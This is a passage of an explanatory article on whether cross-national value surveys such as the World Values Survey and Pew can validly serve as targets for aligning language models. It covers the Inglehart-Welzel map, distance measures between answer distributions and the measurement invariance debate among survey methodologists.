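# Validity problems of cross-national value surveys used as targets for AI alignment

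## National value surveys and their use as targets for language models

In a cross-national value survey, interviewers ask samples of people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, work and politics. Social scientists have run such surveys since 1981. In the early 2020s, AI researchers began giving the questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and measuring how closely a model's answers resembled those of Americans, Russians or Egyptians. Some have since adjusted models to bring their answers closer to the survey responses.

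A survey target is a country's recorded distribution of answers that researchers treat as the standard a model's answers should match. Its suitability depends on whether the figures measure what people in that country value, which survey methodologists debated long before language models existed.

### Who runs the surveys

An association coordinates the World Values Survey (WVS), but a principal investigator in each country raises the money and oversees the interviews, according to a call for more investigators (World Values Survey, 2025). In return, the investigator may add up to 40 questions of local interest and sees the data before the public does. Whether a country is included therefore depends on whether someone has found the funds.

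The World Values Survey has completed seven waves and reached more than 120 countries. In a typical question, the interviewer reads out the statement that employers should favour the country's own people over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The respondent then picks one of five answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

The European Values Study (EVS) began in the same year but has run less often, with a wave every nine years up to 2017. The first wave covered 16 countries, the 2008 wave 47 and the 2017 wave 37, according to *EVS in a nutshell*, a page from FORS, the Swiss social-science centre that handles the country's data. The EVS and the WVS share a core of questions, and anyone can merge their long-run files into the Integrated Values Surveys, which span 1981 to 2022. The joint file for the most recent round alone covers more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries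 and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, runs its Global Attitudes surveys centrally, with its own staff choosing the countries, designing the questionnaire and hiring local firms to do the interviewing. Pew Research Center's *International Surveys* describes the standard design as a probability sample of adults (respondents are selected by chance), usually with at least 1,000 interviews per country, weighted to match official figures on age, gender and education. The 2002 round covered 44 countries. For the 2026 round, Pew interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May.

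Pew's questions follow the news far more than the WVS's do. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Germans who said the United States takes other countries' interests into account fell from 60% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. This is a change of opinion about a government, and hardly anyone would call it a change in German values. The difference matters when someone proposes using the figure as a target for a language model.

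The eighth wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), still in progress, opened in Canada and Thailand in January 2024 with a goal of more than 80 countries. A year later, fieldwork was under way or close to starting in 17 others, while teams in Germany, Mexico, Chile and elsewhere were still seeking funding. South Africa's team has since finished and handed over its data, according to *TRACKING THE PULSE OF THE PEOPLE*, and the Greek think tank diaNEOsis published results for Greece in spring 2026. The WVS and the European Values Study agreed to collect data jointly in Europe, where the first country began interviewing in December 2025, according to the latter's *Survey 2026*. In May 2026 the WVS news page still listed no release of wave 8 data. Researchers who score models in 2026 therefore tend to use wave 7, whose interviews nearly all date from 2017 to 2022.

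### The Inglehart-Welzel map

Much of the AI work relies on a single cultural map, devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, that places each country at a point on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how important religion and authority are in a society. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance. Answers to ten survey questions, five for each axis, determine a country's position. The wordings here are shortened from *Inglehart’s values*, a list of the survey items.

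| Axis | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional / secular-rational | How important is God in your life? | 1 to 10 |
| | Is abortion justifiable? | never to always |
| | How proud are you of your nationality? | four steps |
| | Would more respect for authority be good or bad? | good, bad, don't mind |
| | Which qualities should children learn at home? | choices from a list |
| Survival / self-expression | How happy are you? | four steps |
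| | Have you signed a petition? | have, might, never would |
| | Is homosexuality justifiable? | never to always |
| | Can you trust most people? | yes, or one must be careful |
| | Which national goals matter most? | first and second choice of four |

For the list question on children, analysts use four of the qualities. Obedience and religious faith count towards the traditional end, and independence and determination count towards the secular one. For the list question on national goals, respondents choose among keeping order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech.

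To draw the map, an analyst first standardises the ten answers, subtracting each question's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten that captures as much of the variation between respondents as a single number can, and after it a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remainder. A rotation turns the two axes so that each question bears mainly on one of them. The last step is a rescaling:

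x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Here PC1 and PC2 are a respondent's two scores. A country's place on the map is the average over its respondents, and over its surveys if it has taken part more than once.

When Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the map from 393,536 responses in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, the two scores captured 39% of the variation between individuals. The corresponding figure for country averages is above 70%, so the map is a decent summary of differences between countries but a rather poor one of differences between individuals. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) nonetheless presents the two axes as what human belief systems boil down to. It also stresses that countries keep "astoundingly stable" positions relative to one another from wave to wave, and describes humanity's drift towards the secular,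 self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression". A developer who tunes a model to a country in the opposite corner implicitly sets aside that moral judgement.

### From survey archives to language models

In June 2023 a team at the AI company Anthropic released GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with answers from people in many countries. The dataset, described in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), contains 2,203 questions from Pew and 353 from wave 7 of the WVS. About 86% of this widely used test of "global values" therefore comes from Pew, the more topical of the two sources, although Pew also asks moral questions, such as whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable.

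For each question, the researchers compared the probability that an Anthropic model gave to each answer option with the share of respondents in each country who chose it. They scored similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and does not depend on the order of the options. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

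The answers to individual questions are more informative than the ranking. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. A further experiment tested whether naming a country would bring the model's answers closer to that country's. When told to answer as someone from Russia would, the model gave a probability of 73.9% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians had chosen. It gave 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians had chosen. The model greatly exaggerated Russians' disapproval, and the size of the error could be measured only by comparison with the survey.

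In a paper published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, Tao and colleagues placed the models themselves on the map. They posed the ten questions to five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and told them to answer as an average human being. For every model but GPT-3, they averaged the answers over ten wordings of that instruction. They then computed the models' positions with the same formulas used for the human data. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When the instruction named a country of birth and residence, GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland.

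These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the procedure, even though two of its ten questions don't apply to a language model. One concerns how happy the respondent is, and the other whether the respondent has signed a petition. The model's answers to both still affect its position on the map. Later researchers removed some such questions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, kept 144 questions from wave 7 after removing those that require actual experience. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, kept 101 and left out life satisfaction and self-rated health.

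GlobalOpinionQA compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of a country's answers, whereas the map represents each country as a single point. A model can match that point exactly while resembling almost no one who lives there.

### Describing, scoring and training

Researchers put this data to three uses that call for very different amounts of trust in it.

Researchers may compare a model's answers with survey answers simply to describe the model. Durmus and colleagues did this, and declined to make any definite claim about how much a model ought to represent each country. Wedgwood and colleagues likewise say they are agnostic about whether a close match is good. Even a badly flawed survey can serve this purpose, because GPT-4o's answers are closer to the recorded Finnish answers than to the recorded Jordanian ones whatever those records measure.

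Scoring models against survey results adds the assumption that a closer match is better. Liu and colleagues propose the average human opinion distribution as a plausible goal for models and hypothesize that it is the ideal one. They also classify countries by whether a model aligns with them too much, too little or about right. These judgments are valid only if the survey answers reflect people's actual opinions.

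The most demanding use is distributional matching, which means training or prompting a model so that its spread of answers resembles a population's. Some researchers fine-tune a model, adjusting its internal weights, on survey data. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method between scoring and training, in which a program searches for the instructions that bring a model closest to a country's point on the map without changing its weights. Errors in a training target affect the answers the model gives its users, whereas errors in a score mislead only the people who read it.

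### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Take an invented question with four ordered answers, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", one invented country and two invented models.

| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Dissimilarity index | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Model A | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
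| Model B | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The dissimilarity index is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to be equal. It is half the sum of the absolute differences for each option, which is (30 + 20 + 10 + 0) / 2 = 30% for model A and (30 + 0 + 0 + 30) / 2 = 30% for model B. Statisticians also call it total variation distance, and Wedgwood and colleagues use it for questions whose options have no natural order.

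The Wasserstein distance is the average number of scale points by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered options, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the running totals. The country's running totals after the first three options are 40, 70 and 90%, and model A's are 10, 60 and 90%, so the distance is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.40 scale points. Model B's are 10, 40 and 60%, which gives 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.90. To match the country's distribution, three in ten of model B's answers must move the full length of the scale, while two in ten of model A's must move one step and one in ten must move two.

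Liu and colleagues convert the distance into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the number of steps on the scale, here three, and subtracting the result from one. Model A scores 0.87 and model B 0.70. Scores of this kind make the match look closer than it is. GPT-5, the best model in their tests, averaged 0.86 across countries, which is about what model A gets here with three in ten answers in the wrong place.

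Both measures treat the country's row as correct. Suppose that part of the 40% under "agree strongly" came from a local habit of choosing the most emphatic option, whatever the question. A model without the habit would score worse, and a developer who trained the model to close the gap would be teaching it to answer more emphatically.

### The case for survey targets

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what its users take it to measure. The thing that a set of questions is meant to measure, such as religiosity or support for democracy, is called the construct. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeat the textbook rule that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. If half a country gives interviewers the same false but polite answer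 in every wave, the resulting figure is reliable but not valid.

Nguyen and Ahmad reran the map exercise with twelve models and found that changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model by as much as 2.4 map units, which is as far as GPT-4o stood from the average country. The WVS reports that countries' positions are stable from wave to wave, which suggests that the human survey data are much more reliable than the models' answers, but does not establish that they are valid.

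Defenders of survey targets can fairly argue that a model developed without surveys still reflects somebody's opinions. In the model that Durmus and colleagues studied, the human ratings used in training came mainly from North Americans, mostly in English. Tao and colleagues suspect that the values of American development teams also influence models. Wedgwood and colleagues note that the WVS lets researchers compare models with people culture by culture, whereas much other work treats "human preferences" as uniform. By this argument, a survey target only has to be better than relying on a few thousand raters and the preferences of the people who wrote their guidelines.

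The survey data are also public. Anyone can download the WVS and EVS files, read how each national team drew its sample, recompute a model's score and dispute it. Nobody outside a company can do that with its internal rating instructions. Liu and colleagues chose the WVS because its latest wave spans 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, and because its rules require a translation into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first. By their count, there are more than 50 translations. Durmus and colleagues give the practical reason that multiple-choice answers are easy to score objectively, and Tao and colleagues cite evidence that people's WVS answers correlate with their behavior.

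This case is serious, but most of it concerns openness and reach, and only the last point, the link with behaviour, directly concerns validity. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged this when they wrote that they had inherited all the assumptions and caveats of the social science behind the surveys.

### Where error can enter

The pollsters are frank about those caveats. Pew Research Center (2025) warns that question wording and practical difficulties can bias findings, over and above the sampling error it publishes. Pew Research Center (2026) keeps some of its 2023 data from India in a separate table, because the share of people who gave no answer differed too much for a direct comparison. And three weeks into the 2026 fieldwork the United States and Israel went to war with Iran; the analysis by Wike and colleagues suggests that views of the United States soured in some countries as the interviewing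 went on. Between a person's values and a published percentage, error can enter at any of these points:

- The sampling frame, the list or map from which researchers draw the people to interview, omits part of the population.
- Some of the people drawn are never at home or refuse, and they may differ from those who take part.
- The construct itself, "democracy" for instance, differs from one country to the next.
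- A translation makes the question stronger, weaker or simply different.
- The respondent has no opinion and produces one on the spot, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.
- The respondent answers by comparison with compatriots, so that a devout person in a very devout country reports middling faith.
- The respondent gives the answer that seems approved of or safe (social desirability bias).
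- The respondent has a response style, such as agreeing with every statement or favouring the ends of the scale.
- The interviewer's presence, or the switch from a doorstep to a telephone or a web page, alters the answer.
- An election, a war or a scandal in the week of the interview moves opinion for a while.
- Analysts drop the "don't know" answers and compute percentages from the people who remain.
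- Weights correct the sample for age, gender and education but miss whatever else sets it apart.
- Analysts fold several questions into one index, or a whole country into one average.

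## Statistical tests of whether a scale means the same in every country

Some of these errors show up in the data. If a translator makes one question harsher than the original, people in that country will give it lower answers than their replies to related questions would suggest. Statisticians have used this idea to develop several related tests for scales, which are sets of questions that researchers combine to measure one construct. The tests check for measurement invariance, which means that a construct and its questions are related in the same way in every group compared.

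Value surveys mostly do badly on these tests. Specialists have argued for a decade about how much that matters, and developers who use these surveys as alignment targets are taking a side, even if they don't realize it.

### The measurement model

The tests start from an equation for one person's answer to one question:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

For example, respondents to the World Values Survey rate how justifiable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The construct is a person's general tolerance in such matters, which nobody can observe directly. Each question's loading is how many points the answer rises when tolerance rises by one unit. Its intercept is the answer a person with zero tolerance would give, so it reflects how easy the question is to answer favorably. The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as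 a bad mood or a misheard word.

Analysts estimate loadings from the correlations between answers. If people who accept divorce also tend to accept abortion, the two questions have something in common, and a stronger correlation means they share more. Analysts estimate intercepts from each question's average answer. If a country's average on one question is lower than its overall tolerance would predict, as estimated from all three questions, that question has a low intercept there.

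Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, treat invariance as a series of steps, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions load on which construct | The make-up of the construct, but no numbers |
| Metric | The size of the loadings as well | How the construct relates to other things, such as age or voting |
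| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Country averages |

Any ranking or map of countries needs the scalar level. Suppose people in countries A and B are equally tolerant, averaging 5 on a construct that runs from 0 to 10. Every question has a loading of 0.6 and an intercept of 2, except that in B the question about homosexuality has an intercept of 0.5, perhaps because the local word for it sounds like a criminal charge.

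| | Divorce | Abortion | Homosexuality | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Country B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.5 | 4.5 |

B comes out half a point less tolerant than A, although its people hold the same values. A bigger sample doesn't remove this false gap and only makes it look more certain. With 1,000 interviews in each country and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the gap is about 0.09, so half a point is more than five standard errors. With 10,000 interviews in each, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

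*Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* reports a simulation in which unequal intercepts substantially distorted the difference between groups' average scores, while unequal loadings had only small effects.

### How researchers run the tests

The standard method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst states in advance which questions belong to which construct, and a program finds the loadings and intercepts that best reproduce the correlations and averages in each country's data. The analyst runs the model three times, first letting each country have its own loadings and intercepts, then forcing the loadings to be equal across countries, and finally forcing the intercepts to be equal as well. Each restriction makes the model fit the data less well, and the analyst has to decide whether the loss is small enough to ignore.

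With tens of thousands of respondents, an ordinary significance test flags differences too small to matter, so most researchers look at two summary measures instead. When the model reproduces the data well, the comparative fit index (CFI) is close to 1 and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is close to 0. A popular rule of thumb is that a level of invariance fails if the restriction lowers the CFI by more than 0.01 and raises the RMSEA by more than 0.015. Sokolov (2021) points out in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* that this rule comes from simulations with two groups. Some methodologists roughly double both thresholds when there are more than ten groups.

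Full scalar invariance rarely holds across dozens of countries, so researchers have developed looser alternatives. The oldest is partial invariance, in which the analyst lets the parameters of the worst-fitting questions differ between countries and compares countries on the rest. At least two questions per construct must have the same parameters in every country, and methodologists disagree about whether two are enough.

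Bayesian approximate invariance allows for small differences between countries rather than requiring them to be exactly zero. The analyst assumes in advance that the differences in loadings and intercepts centre on zero with some small variance. With a variance of 0.01, 95% of the differences should lie within about 0.2 of zero. If a model with this assumption fits the data, the analyst treats the scale as comparable enough. Early work put the tolerable variance as high as 0.05, but later simulations cited by Sokolov suggest that accurate country rankings may need 0.005 to 0.01.

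Alignment, a third option, does not give a pass-or-fail result. The program lets loadings and intercepts differ freely between countries, then chooses the country averages and spreads that leave as few questions as possible with noticeable differences. In effect, this assumes that most questions work alike nearly everywhere and a few work very differently. Methodologists have suggested that the results are safe to use if the share of loadings and intercepts that differ noticeably is small enough, but they disagree on whether the limit should be 20%, 25% or 29%. If the share is higher, the analyst can generate artificial data from the fitted model and check whether alignment recovers the averages used to generate them.

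### Results for values, trust and democracy

The European Social Survey is a fair first test because it has strict sampling rules and a theory-based values questionnaire. Davidov and colleagues used answers from 39,596 people in 20 countries, collected in 2002 and 2003. Respondents read 21 short portraits, for instance of a person who likes to do things in her own original way, and said how much each person was like them. The portraits cover the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and self-direction.

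Davidov and colleagues merged three pairs of values that were too close to tell apart, which left seven. The CFI stayed at 0.91 when they made the loadings equal across countries, which suggests that people in all 20 countries understood the portraits in much the same way. When they also made the intercepts equal, the CFI fell to 0.82, and they concluded that researchers should not compare the average importance of these values across all 20 countries at once.

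Comparisons between fewer countries were still possible. For Denmark and Spain alone, the researchers let five of the 21 intercepts differ between the two countries and got a model that fitted the data. By its estimates, Spaniards attach much more importance to security than Danes do (0.91 points on a six-point answer scale), Danes attach more to hedonism (0.40 points), and the two do not differ on stimulation.

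The looser methods have since produced results more favourable to this theory. Sokolov, in *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), reports that Cieciuch and colleagues established approximate invariance across countries for a newer scale that distinguishes 19 values, and that another team did so for attitudes to immigration in the European Social Survey. These are the strongest results in favour of comparing countries on such questions. They don't automatically apply to the Inglehart-Welzel map, which reduces ten questions on rather different subjects to two numbers.

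The record is worse outside Europe. *Comparative Survey Analysis* (Meuleman, Davidov and Seddig 2018) introduces a journal issue on comparability for which the political scientist Wiebke Breustedt examined political trust in 32 democracies, using 46,315 respondents from wave 6 of the World Values Survey. Respondents rated their confidence in the police, the courts, the government, political parties, parliament and the civil service. Breustedt had to drop the civil service, which people may see either as an arm of the government or as merely carrying out the law. The remaining five questions were split into two constructs, trust in representative bodies and trust in those that implement the law. The weakest level of invariance then held in 19 of the 32 countries. Full invariance held in three, all of them post-communist countries in eastern and south-eastern Europe.

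Vera Lomazzi's paper in the same issue, on attitudes to gender roles in 59 countries, had more hopeful results. The statistical method called alignment suggested that valid comparisons were possible across a wider range of countries than the standard method would allow.

The values behind the map do particularly badly on these tests. In a 2016 paper, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested emancipative values, Welzel's later version of the self-expression axis, and secular values, which make up the other axis. According to Sokolov, their program could not find a solution for a single model of 98 countries, and they reported results on emancipative values for only three Western groups of countries and sub-Saharan Africa. Their findings suggest that secular values have problems as well. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), the sociologist Maksim Rudnev reports that he and a colleague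 had earlier tried much the same tests, and that their models did not converge either, because there was too much non-invariance.

Sokolov then repeated the test on all ten of Welzel's cultural zones. The index of emancipative values has twelve questions in four groups: autonomy, equality, choice and voice. Several of the map's questions are also in the index, including those on abortion, homosexuality and national goals. Even configural invariance failed. In every zone at least one question had a loading below 0.30, which is about the lowest that methodologists accept. To get the program to produce an answer, Sokolov had to drop two questions in some zones. He dropped the one on whether men should have priority for scarce jobs in three of the Western zones, and the one on protecting free speech in five zones. He concludes that researchers should not use the index to compare countries.

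Choice, also known as pro-choice values, did much better than the other three groups. It consists of the questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality. It still fails the standard test across the ten zones by a wide margin, as the CFI falls from 1.000 to 0.911 with equal loadings and to 0.557 with equal intercepts. It passes under the Bayesian method. Sokolov then compared individual countries, wave by wave, and the scale passed in waves 1, 2, 3 and 5. It passed in wave 6 after he freed the question on homosexuality, and in wave 4 only after he removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

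The scale passed under a slightly lenient standard. Sokolov allowed a variance of 0.05 when comparing countries. He reports that stricter values between 0.01 and 0.03 also worked, depending on the wave, but the more recent simulations support a lower limit. The correction also changes countries' relative positions. Simple averages of the three questions correlate with the corrected scores at between 0.905 and 0.935 in three of the four waves he checked, but at only 0.817 in wave 4.

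In both difficult waves, the countries that fitted worst were all ones Sokolov classes as Islamic. In most of them, acceptance of homosexuality was barely correlated with acceptance of divorce and abortion, though those two were correlated with each other. Sokolov thinks this reflects real opinion, because Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits divorce and abortion in some circumstances. If he is right, the questionnaire has correctly detected a difference in how people organise their moral views. But a simple average of the three questions, used as a measure of tolerance, still has a different make-up in Jordan than in Sweden.

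Ippel, Gelissen and Moors, whose work Sokolov summarises, tested the map's question on national goals using surveys from ten Western European countries between 1976 and 1997. The question worked consistently over time in every country except Denmark, but it did not work the same way across countries. A country with a constant bias would keep a stable position on the map, so the stable positions that the World Values Survey points to do not rule out such bias.

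Support for democracy shows how much can depend on the choice of method. Sokolov's 2021 study used 89,565 respondents in 60 countries, who rated from 1 to 10 how essential various things are to democracy, including free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women. Neither the standard test nor the Bayesian one could establish that countries' averages were comparable. Under the alignment method, the loadings were mostly consistent across countries, but the intercepts deviated in 37% to 55% of countries, depending on the question. Yet when Sokolov tested the method on artificial data, it recovered the countries' averages almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.98. He concludes that the measure is usable. A sceptic could reply that the artificial data came from the fitted model, so the test shows only that the method works if the model is right.

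### What a failed test means

Inglehart and Welzel replied to Alemán and Woods that a set of questions should be judged by its links to variables outside the set, not by its internal coherence. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, argue that a construct can show no coherence among individuals and still be strongly linked to other variables when whole countries are compared. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel again objected that scholars who insist on internal coherence disqualify measures that demonstrably work.

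Behind the quarrel are two ideas of what an index is. In a reflective measure the construct produces the answers, much as an infection produces both fever and a cough, so the answers ought to rise and fall together. The equation above describes a measure of this kind. In a formative measure the answers make up the construct. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol: a survey can add up the units people drink without expecting those who drink one kind of drink to drink the others. The simplest version, which Sokolov (2021) writes out in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, is just a sum:

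index = answer 1 + answer 2 + answer 3

Nothing on the right-hand side has to correlate with anything else, so a factor analysis that looks for correlations is the wrong test.

Sokolov accepts this for some measures. His study of democracy also covers what he calls authoritarian notions of it, the belief that army takeovers, religious control of the law and obedience to rulers are essential features. The three questions about these beliefs fail even the configural test, but he defends their sum as a reasonable measure of misunderstanding of democracy. *The Index of Emancipative Values* argues instead that emancipative values are a reflective construct.

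The formative defence leaves few ways to find out that an index is wrong. Sokolov built an artificial case with three components, two of which raise an outcome while the third lowers it. A researcher who simply adds them up gets an index that predicts the outcome well, with a standardised effect of 0.445, and never learns that one of the components lowers it.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) later added a more technical argument in *Non-invariance?*, which first appeared in 2021. They argue that a main source of failed tests is arithmetic. Answer scales have a top and a bottom, so when a country's average is near either one, its answers have little room to vary.

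In a hypothetical country where half the people accept divorce and half accept homosexuality, the two answers can correlate perfectly. In another, half accept divorce but only 2% accept homosexuality. Even if all of that 2% also accept divorce, the correlation cannot exceed 0.14, because nearly everyone gives the same answer about homosexuality. A factor analysis of the raw answers will produce a weak loading in the second country, even if people there understand both questions. This effect could partly explain what Sokolov found for homosexuality in Islamic countries.

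Two groups replied in the same journal. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) object that Welzel's side never properly justified the claim that values are formative. They add that existing statistical models for ordered categories estimate a continuous leaning behind each recorded answer, and so can cope better with answers that pile up at one end. In the example, such a model could in principle recover the full strength of the link, but in a sample of 1,000 it would have to do so from 20 people. Sokolov used this type of method on the full emancipative index, which still failed, so the limits of the answer scale are unlikely to fully explain that failure.

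Their last and most damaging objection is that validating an index by its correlation with something else, such as the quality of a country's institutions, requires assuming that the index is already comparable across countries, which is the point in dispute. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, make a similar point using simulations and the choice questions from the World Values Survey. They accept that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but argue that bias may still contribute to a correlation that theory predicts.

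Sokolov used a simulation to show that bias can produce a strong correlation between country averages. Welzel and Inglehart had noted that choice and voice correlate at only 0.22 among individuals but at 0.62 among countries, and argued that weak coherence within countries is therefore irrelevant. Sokolov generated 100,000 artificial people with a weak link between two attitudes and assigned them at random to 100 countries. The country averages correlated at about 0.25. When he gave each country a small bias that affected both attitudes in a similar way, the correlation rose to 0.55. The simulation is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because countries filled at random hardly differ from one another, so even a small bias easily outweighs the differences between them.

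Sometimes the correction changes very little. Inglehart, Puranen and Welzel reported that people in countries with strong pro-choice values are less willing to fight for their country. Sokolov redid the analysis for 58 countries with his corrected scores and found the same link, which the simple averages had overstated by about 13%.

Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) maintained their position in *Against the Mainstream*. They offered a mathematical proof that differences between averages on closed scales produce non-invariance, and argued that this kind of non-invariance does not reduce the predictive power of emancipative values.

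### The argument since 2025

Kusano and colleagues (2025) reopened the question from a psychological perspective in *The mismeasure of culture*. They point out that invariance testing grew out of worries about fairness in selecting individuals, where a test that favours one ethnic group over another does harm. They argue that researchers who compare cultures are looking for group differences and so have no reason to use a tool that treats those differences as a nuisance.

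The test case is an eight-statement scale on whether people think their society is fair, with data from 30 countries. The factor model fitted badly in countries where nearly everyone agreed that their society was unfair, such as Lebanon and Serbia. Scalar invariance held only in the group of countries where opinion was most divided, which included Britain, the United States and Russia. The countries' simple average scores tracked the quality of government fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60. Statistical alignment shrank the differences between countries to a fifth of their size, and the aligned scores tracked two of the three outside measures less closely than the simple averages did.

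This is good evidence for the arithmetic argument but weaker evidence against the alignment method, because 52% of the loadings and intercepts were non-invariant, about twice the usual limit for trusting aligned scores. In addition, most of the respondents were students.

A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that researchers should stop requiring invariance before they compare countries, but doubts that correlations with outside measures can replace it. In a simulation modeled on the 30-country data, shifted intercepts generally made those correlations weaker and less stable. Bias in the same direction as the construct inflated the correlation, while bias in the opposite direction hid a real one. A researcher therefore can't tell from a correlation of 0.60 whether the country averages are free of bias.

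Bratt compared simple averages of three trust questions with scores from the statistical alignment method, using every round of the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2024 (546,954 respondents in 39 countries). Across countries, the two were nearly interchangeable, with correlations of at least 0.994 for trust in other people and 0.983 for trust in politics. Even a single question gave correlations of at least 0.96. Agreement was sometimes weaker within one country over time, with a correlation of only 0.786 for political trust in Belgium. The simple averages also had confidence intervals that were too narrow.

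Bratt then tried the test on a known fault. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust dropped sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round, when the interviewers came back. The answers were clearly not comparable with those from countries that had kept their interviewers, but the invariance test did not detect the problem. For political trust, the share of non-invariant loadings and intercepts was lowest in the faulty round, at 18.3%, compared with 27.1% in the round before and 23.0% in the round after.

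A factor analysis can find a question that works differently from the others, but not a bias that affects the whole set, such as a national habit of giving low answers. In the worked example, suppose people in country B gave answers 1.5 points lower on all three questions instead of one. All three averages would be 3.5, so no question would stand out, and the program would estimate B's tolerance as (3.5 − 2) / 0.6 = 2.5 when it is really 5.

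Several points are no longer in serious doubt, though not every methodologist accepts them. A failed test does not show that people understood the questions differently, because answers that pile up at one end of the scale can also cause a failure. Neither a passed test nor plausible correlations with other variables show that the averages are comparable. Averaging over many respondents removes random error but not a shared bias. *Advancing Comparative Research*, a 2026 editorial, therefore proposes a broader framework that combines measurement theory with work on causal inference and survey error. Researchers have not settled whether the two axes of the map are reflective or formative, or how far the faults shift any given country's position on it.

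### Map coordinates and single questions

The findings on emancipative and secular values are directly relevant to map coordinates because the coordinates are composites. An analyst calculates each country's coordinates by applying the same weights to every respondent's answers and then averaging. The coordinates represent the same values in every country only if the intercepts are equal.

Suppose, for illustration, that one of the map's ten-point questions has a standard deviation of 3 and a weight of 0.3 in its axis. The 1.5-point shift from the worked example would then be half a standard deviation. It would move the country's score by 0.15, or about 0.27 map units after the map's rescaling by 1.81. Tao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was 0.36 units from Jordan when instructed to answer as a Jordanian. One badly translated question could account for most of a gap that size, or could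 make a larger gap look that small. Jordan is also among the six countries that Sokolov had to remove from wave 6 before the unmodified pro-choice scale would fit.

Treating the map as a formative summary does not avoid the problem, because a mistranslation still changes the sum of the ten answers, even though the answers don't need to correlate with each other.

Most of the AI work, however, matches models to the distribution of answers to one question at a time. Durmus and colleagues did this with 2,556 questions, Liu and colleagues with 144. Factor analysis can't test a question on its own. If country B's average for homosexuality is 3.5, that may be because its people have a tolerance of 5 and the question has an intercept of 0.5, or because they have a tolerance of 2.5 and the question has the usual intercept of 2. Only the answers to the other two questions can distinguish between these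 explanations, and they aren't part of the target. So whether single-question targets are comparable across countries remains untested. The full error of 1.5 points also stays in the target, whereas averaging the three questions reduced it to half a point. Sokolov notes that the bias on a single question can be as large as a third of the answer scale.

Bratt found that a single trust question ranks European countries almost exactly as the best statistical model does, which is reassuring for rankings. But the correlation would be just as high if every country's answers were a full point too low, and a model trained to match the distribution of answers would learn that error. Where a questionnaire contains companion questions, as it does for divorce, abortion and homosexuality, a developer could at least test whether the set means the same in every country before tuning a model to any one of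 them. For a question without companions, the evidence has to come from outside the survey answers.

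## Comparisons of the same question in different languages

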